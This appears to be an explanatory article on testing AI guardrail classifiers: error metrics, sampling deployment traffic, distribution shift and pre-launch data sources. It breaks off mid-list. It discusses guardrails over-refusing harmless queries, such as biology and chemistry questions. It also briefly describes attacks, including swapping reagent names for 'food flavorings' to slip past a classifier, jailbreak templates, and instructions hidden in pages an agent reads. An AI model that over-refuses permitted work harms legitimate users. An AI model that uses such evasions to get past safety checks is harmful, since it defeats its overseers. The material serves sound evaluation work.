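# Guardrail evaluation data: checking it against real traffic and splitting it for training and testing

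## What a guardrail test measures and why the data matters

A guardrail is a filter that sits before or after an AI model and decides whether each query or answer may pass. Companies that run chat assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots use guardrails to stop requests for harmful material, such as weapons instructions or malware, and answers that supply it. Most guardrails are machine-learning models themselves, and they let some harmful queries through and block some harmless ones. A developer measures how often each error happens by running the guardrail on an evaluation set, a collection of examples for which the right decision is known. The resulting error rates describe only those examples. They may or may not hold for deployment traffic, meaning the queries and answers the guardrail will process in real use, depending on where the examples came from and what the developer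 did with them before the test.

### From input to decision

A guardrail classifier scores how harmful a piece of text seems, compares the score with a threshold, and then allows, blocks or escalates the text. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard screens the prompt before the main model runs, so the model doesn't have to answer blocked prompts. An output guard screens the answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request.

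Some guardrails evaluate the whole exchange, with prompts and answers together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains why the company moved to this design. During testing, attackers had told the model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so the answer looked harmless when read without the prompt. In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half.

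*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a small guardrail whose parts are all visible. It is built for prompts in Bangla, including Bangla in Latin letters, mixed with English or in regional dialect. A logistic model takes short runs of characters and words, plus a few numbers such as prompt length, and outputs three probabilities that add up to one. These are the probabilities that the prompt is unsafe, safe, or "safe-sensitive" (a delicate subject that still deserves a helpful reply). If the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, the guardrail refuses. Otherwise it computes an uncertainty score, one minus the largest of the three probabilities, and sends the prompt to review if that score is at least 0.45. Everything else passes. For example, a prompt with probabilities of 0.40 unsafe, 0.35 safe and 0.25 safe-sensitive is not refused, but it goes to review because its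 uncertainty is 0.60.

Escalation makes errors harder to count. In Hassan and Hossain's experiments, a prompt sent to review never reached the main model, and the user got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification. For a harmless user, that is nearly as bad as a block. In Anthropic's system, a lightweight first stage passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing and the user may never notice. Anyone reporting an error rate therefore needs to say which stage it describes and whether "flagged" includes escalation.

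### The metrics, from one table of counts

Each test example pairs a text with the decision the guardrail should make. In the file format of OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, a sentence containing someone's email address is labeled "true" for the personal-data filter and "false" for the moderation filter. "Harmful" therefore always means "harmful under this guardrail's policy".

Suppose a tester runs a guardrail on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples and gets these counts:

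| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,550 | 5,450 | 10,000 |

The usual metrics are ratios of these numbers.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of examples that are harmful | 5,000 / 10,000 | 50% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of harmful examples that the guardrail flags | 4,500 / 5,000 | 90% |
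| False positive rate | Share of harmless examples that the guardrail flags | 50 / 5,000 | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged examples that are harmful | 4,500 / 4,550 | 98.9% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.989 × 0.9 / (0.989 + 0.9) | 94.2% |

Some publications report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, or 99% here. Recall and the false positive rate each use only one row of the counts. Precision uses a column, which includes both harmful and harmless examples, so it depends on the 50% base rate that the tester chose. It falls when harmful queries are rarer.

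AUC, the area under the curve, is calculated from the scores before a threshold is applied, so it can't be calculated from this table. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

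A guardrail can rank prompts well and still miss most attacks if its threshold is badly placed. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) compared 15 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On one group of datasets, OpenAI's moderation service had an AUC of 0.905 but a recall of only 7.4%. The published rates imply that it caught about 28 of 376 attacks and wrongly flagged about 15 of 10,327 harmless prompts. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 96.6%, but a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 96.5% because almost all the prompts were harmless. The service sorts content into categories of harm and is not a dedicated jailbreak detector.

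*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for the pair of recall and false positive rate at one fixed threshold. Users experience only the operating point, but publications often omit one of the two rates. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys defences against poisoned documents in AI search systems and lists 12 that were published without a false positive rate at the threshold in use.

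### Training, validation and test sets

Developers use three sets of labelled data. They fit the guardrail on the training set and choose settings such as the threshold on the validation set (or development set). Once the guardrail and its settings are fixed, they measure its performance on the test set.

Hassan and Hossain trained on 1,664 prompts, chose both thresholds on another 348, and measured on a further 354, where recall on unsafe prompts was 88.5%. Had they chosen the thresholds on the 354 test prompts, they would have picked values that happened to suit those prompts, quirks included, and the same guardrail would probably have looked somewhat better than it was. (How much to set aside, often a fifth, is a separate question.)

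### How traffic can differ from the data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a guardrail was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The kind of shift matters because some metrics stay valid under one kind but not another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sets out the standard definitions. Here, $X$ is the input and $Y$ is its correct label.

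In label shift, the base rate $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X|Y)$, the look of the inputs within each class, stays the same. Say a company moves its assistant from an open website to a paid service, and the share of harmful queries drops from 2% to 0.2%, with harmful and harmless queries worded much as before. Recall and the false positive rate carry over, because each one concerns a single class. Precision does not. (Older papers say "prior probability shift", and there are at least half a dozen other names.)

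Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes but the right label for any given input, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. For example, an assistant might launch in Bangladesh, and users might begin writing Bangla in Latin letters. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful in either script, but the guardrail's training data may include very little text like this, so any of its error rates can change. The main remaining weakness of Hassan and Hossain's guard was that it refused harmless prompts written in dialect or with irregular spelling.

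In concept shift, $P(Y|X)$ changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. For example, the operator of a health assistant might decide to allow questions about safer dosing of illegal drugs, which it used to block. The old test labels for those questions would then be wrong, and a guardrail that followed the new policy perfectly would lose points on the old test.

Real changes often don't fit these definitions neatly. Suppose a new jailbreak template spreads on social media and comes to make up most harmful queries. The base rate rises, as in label shift, but harmful queries also look different from before. If the guardrail catches 95% of other harmful queries and 40% of those using the template, its recall is 89.5% when the template accounts for a tenth of harmful queries and 56.5% when it accounts for seven tenths, even though the guardrail itself hasn't changed. González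 and colleagues call this local covariate shift, and note that it would reduce to label shift if the hidden subgroups could be observed separately. A tester who labels the template as its own category can therefore keep the two recall figures and update only the mix. They also warn that the assumption behind label shift, an unchanged $P(X|Y)$, is difficult to verify in practice.

### Two conditions for a score to predict behaviour in use

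A test score predicts how a guardrail will behave in use if the evaluation set is representative and the test examples did not influence the guardrail. An evaluation set is representative here if it gives the same error rates, within a stated margin, as a labelled random sample of deployment traffic would. It can still differ from the traffic in ways that don't affect the error rates.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) counts violations of either condition as leakage. Its list of such errors draws on reviews of 17 scientific fields, where they had affected 329 papers. "Leakage" usually has the narrower meaning of information passing from the test set into training or tuning, which makes the test score too high.

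Test data can be free of leakage and still not represent real traffic. Suppose a bank buys 10,000 prompts from an outside firm to test the guardrail on its customer-service assistant. Nobody who worked on the guardrail has seen them, so there is no leakage. Half the prompts are blunt requests for weapons and malware, and the rest are about recipes and trivia. The guardrail gets the 90% recall and 1% false positive rate shown in the table above. But when real customers ask how a thief could have got their PIN, it blocks many of these questions. The test didn't reveal this problem because none of its harmless prompts mentioned theft or fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar fault in a study on predicting autism, which left out borderline cases. Those cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so results without them are likely to be too optimistic.

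Suppose instead that the bank labels a random sample of last month's real queries. This sample represents traffic about as well as any could. But the engineers train the guardrail on the whole sample and then test it on 2,000 of the same queries. Recall is near 100%, partly because the guardrail has already been trained on the correct labels for those queries, and recall drops on next month's queries. Even without training on the test queries, the engineers could inflate the score, though by less, if they repeatedly read the guardrail's mistakes on them and adjusted the threshold until the score looked good.

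### Sets that mirror traffic and sets that stress the guardrail

A mirroring set imitates deployment traffic to estimate error rates, while a stress set gathers difficult or adversarial examples to find failures and isn't meant to be representative. Anthropic reports a figure of each type for the same system. Over one month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, which estimates what ordinary users experience. Attackers hired or invited to break it made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is useful evidence of robustness, but one in 198,000 is not the rate at which attacks will succeed in deployment, because the result depends on who the attackers were and what they chose to try.

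Stress sets exist because mirroring sets are poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million, even if the sample represents real traffic well.

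The opposite mistake is to read a stress set as a forecast. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that error rates on its Production Benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic". The conversations come from production, but the company built the set around cases its existing models handled badly. Such a set may not even show whether a model is safer than the one before it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on types of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Prompts selected because they had caused trouble before predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. Replaying a representative sample of traffic predicted it in 12 of 13. There are few cases, and they concern language models rather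 than guardrails, but the selection problem is the same.

Making the harmless examples harder can, by itself, greatly change a guardrail's test result. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports the share of harmful prompts blocked minus the share of harmless prompts blocked for two text guardrails. The difference was 87 points for the first guardrail and 80 for the second with ordinary harmless prompts, but 22 and 71 with harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Each guardrail's share of harmful prompts blocked was the same in both cases, so the first guardrail's false positive rate was 65 points higher on the suspicious-looking prompts, while the second's was only 9 points higher.

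A single score over a mixture of datasets is hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis ranks guardrails by their average F1 on three equally weighted datasets. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts from a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest is a hand-built set of 450 prompts, including 250 safe ones with words that often occur in unsafe requests. WildGuardTest combines synthetic and human-written examples. The average favors guardrails that do well on all three, but it doesn't estimate how a guardrail would perform on any particular application's traffic. Artificial Analysis also charts recall and specificity separately and lets readers switch between datasets, and these separate results are more useful than the average.

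A guardrail's overall false positive rate depends on the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a test has 5,000 harmless prompts, of which 4,500 are ordinary and 500 are hard. Guardrail A flags 1% of the ordinary prompts (45) and 30% of the hard ones (150). Guardrail B flags 4% of the ordinary prompts (180) and 3% of the hard ones (15). Both have 195 false positives, an overall rate of 3.9%, but on traffic that is almost all ordinary, B will block about four times as many harmless queries as A. If the test had equal numbers of ordinary and hard prompts, A's rate would be 15.5% and B's would be 3.5%.

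## Defining and sampling the traffic a guardrail will face

To choose between two guardrails for a product, a tester has to know what that product's users send. This requires writing down which traffic the test should represent and then sampling from it.

### Writing down the target

For the bank's customer-service assistant, the target might read:

> The traffic consists of messages that retail customers type into the assistant in the bank's app or on its website, in English, Spanish or Polish, from January to March 2027. Labels follow version 4 of the bank's content policy. Each example is one customer message plus the conversation before it.

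This target excludes bank employees who use the same model through an internal tool, so a good result is only weak evidence of how well the guardrail would work for them. If the bank adds Ukrainian in April, the target changes and the bank needs new examples.

The examples should also be in the form the guardrail will receive. Lakera, which sells a guardrail, advises customers to test on data from their own application and to pass in the user's exact text. Its guide says the most common cause of false positives is a formatting mistake in which the developer puts the application's own instructions in the field meant for the user's message, and the guardrail flags them as an attack.

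The period matters because both the traffic and the guardrail can change. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test of the filter on one of Anthropic's models, warns that the filter, which runs on the company's servers, may change while the model stays the same. A tester should therefore record the date and, where possible, the guardrail's version.

Without a written policy, nobody can say what counts as an error. Lakera's guide gives the example of "How to build a bomb?", which is a dangerous question but not an attempt to manipulate the model. A guardrail set up only to catch manipulation should let the question pass, but a test that labels it "harmful" would count the pass as a miss.

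Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a harder case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that a less capable model answered them. If a student asks how vaccines work and gets the weaker model, the filter was correct under the launch policy but wrong under a policy of blocking only dangerous biology. Anthropic counts such blocks as false positives. That is more useful for anyone who wants to know what users experience, but a tester could defend either way of counting.

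### What counts as one example

An example can be a single message, an exchange, a whole conversation, or a tool output, such as a web page that an AI agent reads. If the guardrail screens tool outputs, they should have their own entry in the target, because an attacker can hide instructions in a page that the user never sees.

The choice of unit changes the error rate. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges, and flags occur independently, it will interrupt about 1% of conversations that are 20 exchanges long. Anthropic's figures use different units. Its 0.05% figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which counts refused queries. For Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. With 20 queries per session and independent flags, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. If flags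 cluster within sessions, the share of queries flagged would be higher.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, and harmful queries are rare in ordinary traffic, so the figure is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate.

### Drawing the sample

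In a simple random sample, every example that fits the target has the same chance of being selected. The tester lists all of them and picks from the list with a random number generator. Taking the first 5,000 from a Monday morning, or the ones that customers complained about, samples a different population.

Messages from one person tend to resemble each other. If the guardrail wrongly flags a customer's first question about a stolen card, it will probably flag the follow-up too. A thousand messages from 50 conversations therefore carry less information than a thousand from a thousand conversations, so testers often take only one or a few messages per user.

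Sampling one message per customer measures how often the average customer's messages get wrongly flagged, which can differ from the false positive rate over all messages. Suppose 900 customers send 10 harmless messages each in a month, and 100 heavy users send 100 each. The guardrail wrongly flags 1% of the first group's messages and 5% of the second group's. The false positive rate over all 19,000 messages is 3.1%. A sample with one message per customer would give 1.4%, because the heavy users send more than half of the messages but make up only a tenth of the sample. The tester can recover the rate per message by weighting each sampled message by the number of messages its sender sent.

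Before people label the sample, someone has to remove personal data. Replacing a real name with "NAME_1" produces text that no customer would type, and the guardrail may score it differently. It is safer to run the guardrail on the original text, inside the system that already stores it, and give labellers an edited copy with invented names and account numbers. If the team can keep only the edited copy, it should first run the guardrail on both versions and count how many decisions change. A filter that detects personal data needs realistic substitutes in any case, since deleting the data would leave it nothing to detect.

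### What the logs leave out

A log may omit some of the traffic, and a random sample of the log will omit it too. For example, some users don't let the company use their conversations, and they may be the ones who discuss illness or legal trouble. Say the log covers 80% of harmless queries and the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of those. Without data on the other 20%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. The extremes are implausible, but a larger sample of the same log wouldn't narrow the range. Counting flags among the users who opted out would narrow it, and the company may be able to do that without storing any text.

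Retention rules also limit what a tester can sample. VKTR reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required business customers to accept 30 days' storage of their traffic, partly to help reduce false positives. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the company deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Under such a rule, a tester who wants to cover a whole year has to draw a sample every month and can't relabel deleted text when the guardrail's policy changes.

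Anthropic then loosened the requirement. *Made with Fable 5.1* says eligible businesses can use the model with no data retention until a new system is ready. That system will keep data in the customer's own cloud, and by default the customer will do any human review. Anthropic developed it with customers in industries including finance, healthcare and law. If many of them adopt it, a sample from Anthropic's own storage will contain too little of their traffic.

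Filters that are already running also remove examples from the log, especially harmful ones. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful queries, an old guardrail blocks 800 of them, and the log keeps only the 200 that got through. If a new guardrail would catch 760 of the blocked queries and 80 of the others, its recall is 84%, but measured on the log alone it is 40% (80 of 200). Logging blocked queries along with the guardrail's decision fixes this.

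Even then, blocking changes the rest of the conversation. A query blocked before the model runs has no answer, so nobody can label the full exchange. With Fable, a weaker model may supply the answer instead. According to an Anthropic help page, users who turn off automatic switching can edit a blocked message and try again. This can leave several near-copies in the log of a request that might have appeared only once without the filter.

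### Finding harmful queries by guardrail score

Random sampling estimates the false positive rate well but recall poorly. If 0.2% of exchanges are harmful, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about 10 harmful ones and 4,990 harmless ones. If the guardrail catches 8 of the 10, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. To get about 500 harmful examples, the tester would have to label 250,000 exchanges, which would take one person about two years at a minute each.

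The tester can reduce the labelling needed by using the guardrail's own scores to choose which exchanges to label. Harmful exchanges are more common among those with high scores, so the tester labels a large share of the high-scoring exchanges and a small share of the low-scoring ones. Each labelled exchange then gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. If the tester labelled one in five exchanges in some score band, each labelled exchange in that band counts as five.

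Take an invented log of a million exchanges and a guardrail that flags scores of 0.5 and above. The tester again has 5,000 labels to spend:

| Score | Exchanges in log | Labelled | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated harmful in log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and above (flagged) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 320 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 90,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 8 | 360 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
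| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | | 328 | 1,960 |

Estimated recall is the weighted number of harmful exchanges that the guardrail flagged, divided by the weighted number of all harmful exchanges:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_{\text{harmful, flagged}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{harmful}} w_i} = \frac{1{,}600}{1{,}960} = 81.6\%, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that exchange $i$ was sampled. Leaving out the weights would wrongly give a recall of 320/328, or 97.6%. The same table also gives an estimate of the false positive rate. The labelled flagged exchanges include 1,680 harmless ones, and multiplying by their weight of 5 gives 8,400, or 0.84% of the estimated 998,040 harmless exchanges in the log.

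Suppose one of the 1,000 low-scoring exchanges had turned out to be harmful. It represents 900 exchanges, so the estimated number of harmful exchanges would rise to 2,860 and recall would drop to 55.9%. A second harmful exchange would lower recall to 42.6%. The false positive rate would hardly change. A single labelling mistake in the low band can change recall just as much, so a second person should check the labels there.

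Even if a random sample of 1,000 exchanges contains no harmful ones, the true share could be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit, roughly three divided by the sample size). In a band of 900,000 exchanges, that would mean 2,700 harmful ones, and recall would be 34%.

In this example the tester has probably labelled too many high-scoring exchanges. Moving 1,000 of those labels to the low band would widen the margin of error on the 1,600 flagged harmful exchanges from about ±160 to ±230, but it would halve the weight of each low-band label to 450. Finding one harmful exchange there would then lower the recall estimate to 66.4% instead of 55.9%. Even after the move, the tester would label a far smaller fraction of the low band than of the high band.

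A second, different classifier can help search the low band. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, with two separate language models used as classifiers. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of the better language-model classifier than the two language-model classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Suppose a second classifier gives high scores to 9,000 of the 900,000 exchanges that the tested guardrail scored below 0.1. If the tester labels 500 of the 9,000, each harmful one adds only 18 to the estimate. The other 891,000 still need their own sample, since both classifiers may miss the same attack.

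The method requires that every exchange have some chance of selection. A tester who never samples exchanges scoring below 0.1 is estimating recall only among those the guardrail already scores as somewhat suspicious. The tester also has to save each selection probability when drawing the sample, because the weights are calculated from them. These weights are exact because the tester chose the probabilities, whereas weights that correct for an unknown difference between two datasets have to be estimated.

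### Error rates by slice

A slice is a part of the traffic that the tester measures separately, such as one language, topic or customer group. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's first paper on its current type of guardrail, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. Their results show why a single rate isn't enough. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. The false positive rate was 1.50% on harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science.

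The paper's explanation is that classifying technical material may require more knowledge of chemistry than the classifier has. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on both benchmarks at the same level of robustness to attacks, which supports this explanation.

The 26% figure comes from exam questions rather than user queries, so it is not the rate working chemists would see. Sharma and colleagues came closer to a realistic rate by testing 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times what they added on ordinary traffic. This sample is still somewhat artificial, because the researchers kept only conversations that a language model rated at least 99% likely to be about chemistry.

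An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate in a small slice of traffic. Suppose specialist chemistry makes up 0.5% of harmless traffic, and a guardrail wrongly blocks 26% of it and 0.25% of everything else. The overall false positive rate is 0.38%. A random sample of 5,000 harmless requests would contain about 25 specialist questions, and if the guardrail blocked 6 of them, the 95% interval for that slice would run from 9% to 45%. To measure the slice more precisely, the tester can label several hundred more specialist questions and give them smaller weights when calculating the overall rate.

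The tester should choose the slices before seeing the results, because with enough slices, a few will look bad by chance. The first slices should be harmless topics close to what the policy forbids and languages that were scarce in training. Some differences are too large to be explained by chance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a hard subset of GPQA fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted its safeguards' refusals as wrong answers.

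### The sample behind the 0.38-point rise

The 0.38-point figure comes from 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues drew at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The sample covers users on the Free and Pro plans, but not businesses that reach the model through their own software. The researchers had set the classifiers' thresholds on other data (WildChat and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse), which makes the estimate more credible.

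In a sample of that size, 0.38% is 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the paper, says the increase was not statistically significant, which doesn't mean it was zero. If one treats the runs with and without classifiers as separate samples, a rise from, say, 50 refusals to 69 could well be chance. But if both runs use the same conversations and the same model answers, the classifiers can only add refusals, so 19 added refusals would be a real effect, with a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.59%.

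The figure is also for a narrow policy. An earlier prototype used a broader policy that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. With that broader policy, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, while the prototype had refused about 44% of that traffic.

In January 2026 Anthropic described the 0.05% refusal rate of its next system as an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations under a chemical-weapons policy. The 0.05% is a share of queries, from a month of shadow deployment in which the classifiers recorded decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 0.073% refusal rate on production traffic for their version of the previous design. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. Two intermediate designs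 refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often per attempt.

Anthropic's later reports mostly give relative changes. In August 2026 it said that a rewritten policy and a retrained classifier had cut Fable 5's biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says that its cybersecurity safeguards block "60% fewer false positives", and the same announcement says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, so the improvement includes requests that the old safeguards blocked on purpose.

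Neither percentage gives the remaining rate. An 85% cut could take biology-related switches from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1 says its classifiers will still block some harmless uses as a precaution. The company's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures.

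## Test queries before launch: public chat logs, synthetic prompts and shadow deployment

A new product has no logs to sample. If the bank has to choose a guardrail in November for an assistant that launches in January, it must test on queries from another chatbot's users, pilot customers, its own staff, or a language model. The gaps in each substitute depend mostly on who wrote the queries and why.

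### Public chat logs

Guardrail developers often use three public logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations with chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The chatbots were free to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where visitors could try 25 models and compare them side by side. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,000 labelled opening messages from the public demo of one of those models, Vicuna.

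| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 | March 30 to April 12, 2023 |
| Size | 1,039,785 conversations | 1,000,000 conversations | 10,166 opening messages |
| English | 53% of turns | 78% of turns | Over 99% |
| Harm labels | Two automatic classifiers | One automatic classifier | Researchers, after an automatic filter cleared the safest-looking messages |

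Zhao and colleagues think that most of WildChat's users came from the IT community. Users didn't need an account, and this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted material they wouldn't request under their own name. At least one of the two classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages. Of those that OpenAI's moderation service flagged, 88.5% were sexual. Just 211 users sent one jailbreak template for writing erotica a total of 3,903 times. Recall on WildChat's flagged messages would therefore mostly measure how well a guardrail detects erotica, which is of little use to a bank worried about fraud.

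Most users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted in batches. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. If such prompts also tended to come early in conversations during the Vicuna demo's first weeks, ToxicChat's 7.1% toxicity rate is probably higher than the rate over whole conversations, because ToxicChat contains only opening messages.

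The datasets also differ in topic. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A guardrail against chemical weapons could easily have a higher false positive rate on LMSYS-Chat-1M than on WildChat just because of those chemistry conversations.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream consumer product. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations over the six months they studied, and from 32% to 17% in WildChat over a longer period. Requests to write text rose from 6% to 12% in Copilot and from 23% to 55% in WildChat. The later part of WildChat contains many prompts built from the same templates, for tasks such as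 translation, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024. A tester who wants newer conversations should at least limit how many come from each template.

Despite these faults, a chatbot log is much closer to chatbot traffic than older moderation data. Lin and colleagues trained the same small model on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. Training on half of ToxicChat gave an F1 of 72.1%, compared with 42.7% for six earlier toxicity datasets combined. Some of that lead comes from training and testing on the same two weeks of traffic from the same demo. But the best of the six older datasets on its own was ConvAbuse (51.6%), which also consists of conversations with AI systems.

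### How WildChat compares with production traffic

In Anthropic's guardrail research, Cunningham and colleagues directly compared refusals on WildChat with refusals on production traffic. They set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, and also reported how much production traffic each refused.

| System | Model it guarded | Refused on WildChat | Refused in production |
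| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% | 0.038% |

WildChat gave the right order of magnitude for the production refusal rate, but overestimated it by a factor of 1.4 for the separate classifiers and 2.6 for the exchange classifier. A developer who wanted to refuse at most 0.1% of production traffic would have met that limit with either system. But the two systems looked identical on WildChat, even though the separate classifiers refused almost twice as much production traffic as the exchange classifier. Applying a correction factor learned from the separate classifiers would have given a forecast of 0.073% for the exchange classifier, nearly double the real figure.

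The comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different models. Users of those models may send different queries, and the models' answers may differ in ways that affect a classifier that reads them. Both rates also include correct refusals, so part of the gap may arise only because WildChat contains more real requests for help with weapons than Claude's traffic does.

Chance can also matter when the target refusal rate is this low. A threshold set to refuse 0.1% of 10,000 conversations depends on the ten or so that score highest, and the true refusal rate for traffic like that in the log could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

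For OpenAI's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They used the rates of 19 types of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rates in ChatGPT. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. In a similar comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

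These results are about the models' behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about guardrails. Still, an error of that size would be acceptable for telling whether a problem affects one query in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but far too large for choosing between a guardrail that refuses 0.05% of queries and one that refuses 0.07%.

WildChat did much worse on the six categories of misbehaviour connected with agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for these categories as for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The log will probably be of little use for testing a coding agent's guardrail.

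### Pilot users and staff

Pilot users are people the company invites to try the product early. They use the real interface and ask about their own accounts, so their harmless messages are probably the best available before launch. But they volunteered, and they know the company reads their messages. A fraudster is unlikely to sign up, and a customer in debt may not want to mention the debt.

Pilots are also small. If 300 customers send 10 messages each and the guardrail wrongly flags 30 of the 3,000, the estimated false positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%, or somewhat wider because messages from the same person resemble each other. That is precise enough to be useful, but recall is much harder to estimate. Even if pilot users sent harmful messages at the same rate as everyone else, say 0.2%, the bank would have only about six to work with.

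Staff are easier to recruit but less typical. An employee who tests the assistant knows what it can do, uses the bank's own terms, and isn't dealing with a real problem such as a stolen card. If the bank asks employees to break the assistant, their messages form a stress set. Williams and colleagues left employee traffic out of the ChatGPT data for their forecasts and studied OpenAI staff's use of coding agents as a separate deployment. The bank could likewise reserve staff messages for testing its internal tool. For the customer assistant, old messages to the bank's human support team may be a better source because real customers wrote them about real problems. However, people write differently to a person than to an assistant, and they have no reason to send a person a jailbreak.

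### Prompts written by a language model

A language model can write thousands of test prompts from a description of the product. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, used this approach for a guardrail that blocks off-topic requests, such as asking a health-policy chatbot for Python code. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe three steps:

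1. The developers write down what the application is for, what counts as misuse, and which edge cases they expect, such as very short prompts or prompts in several languages.
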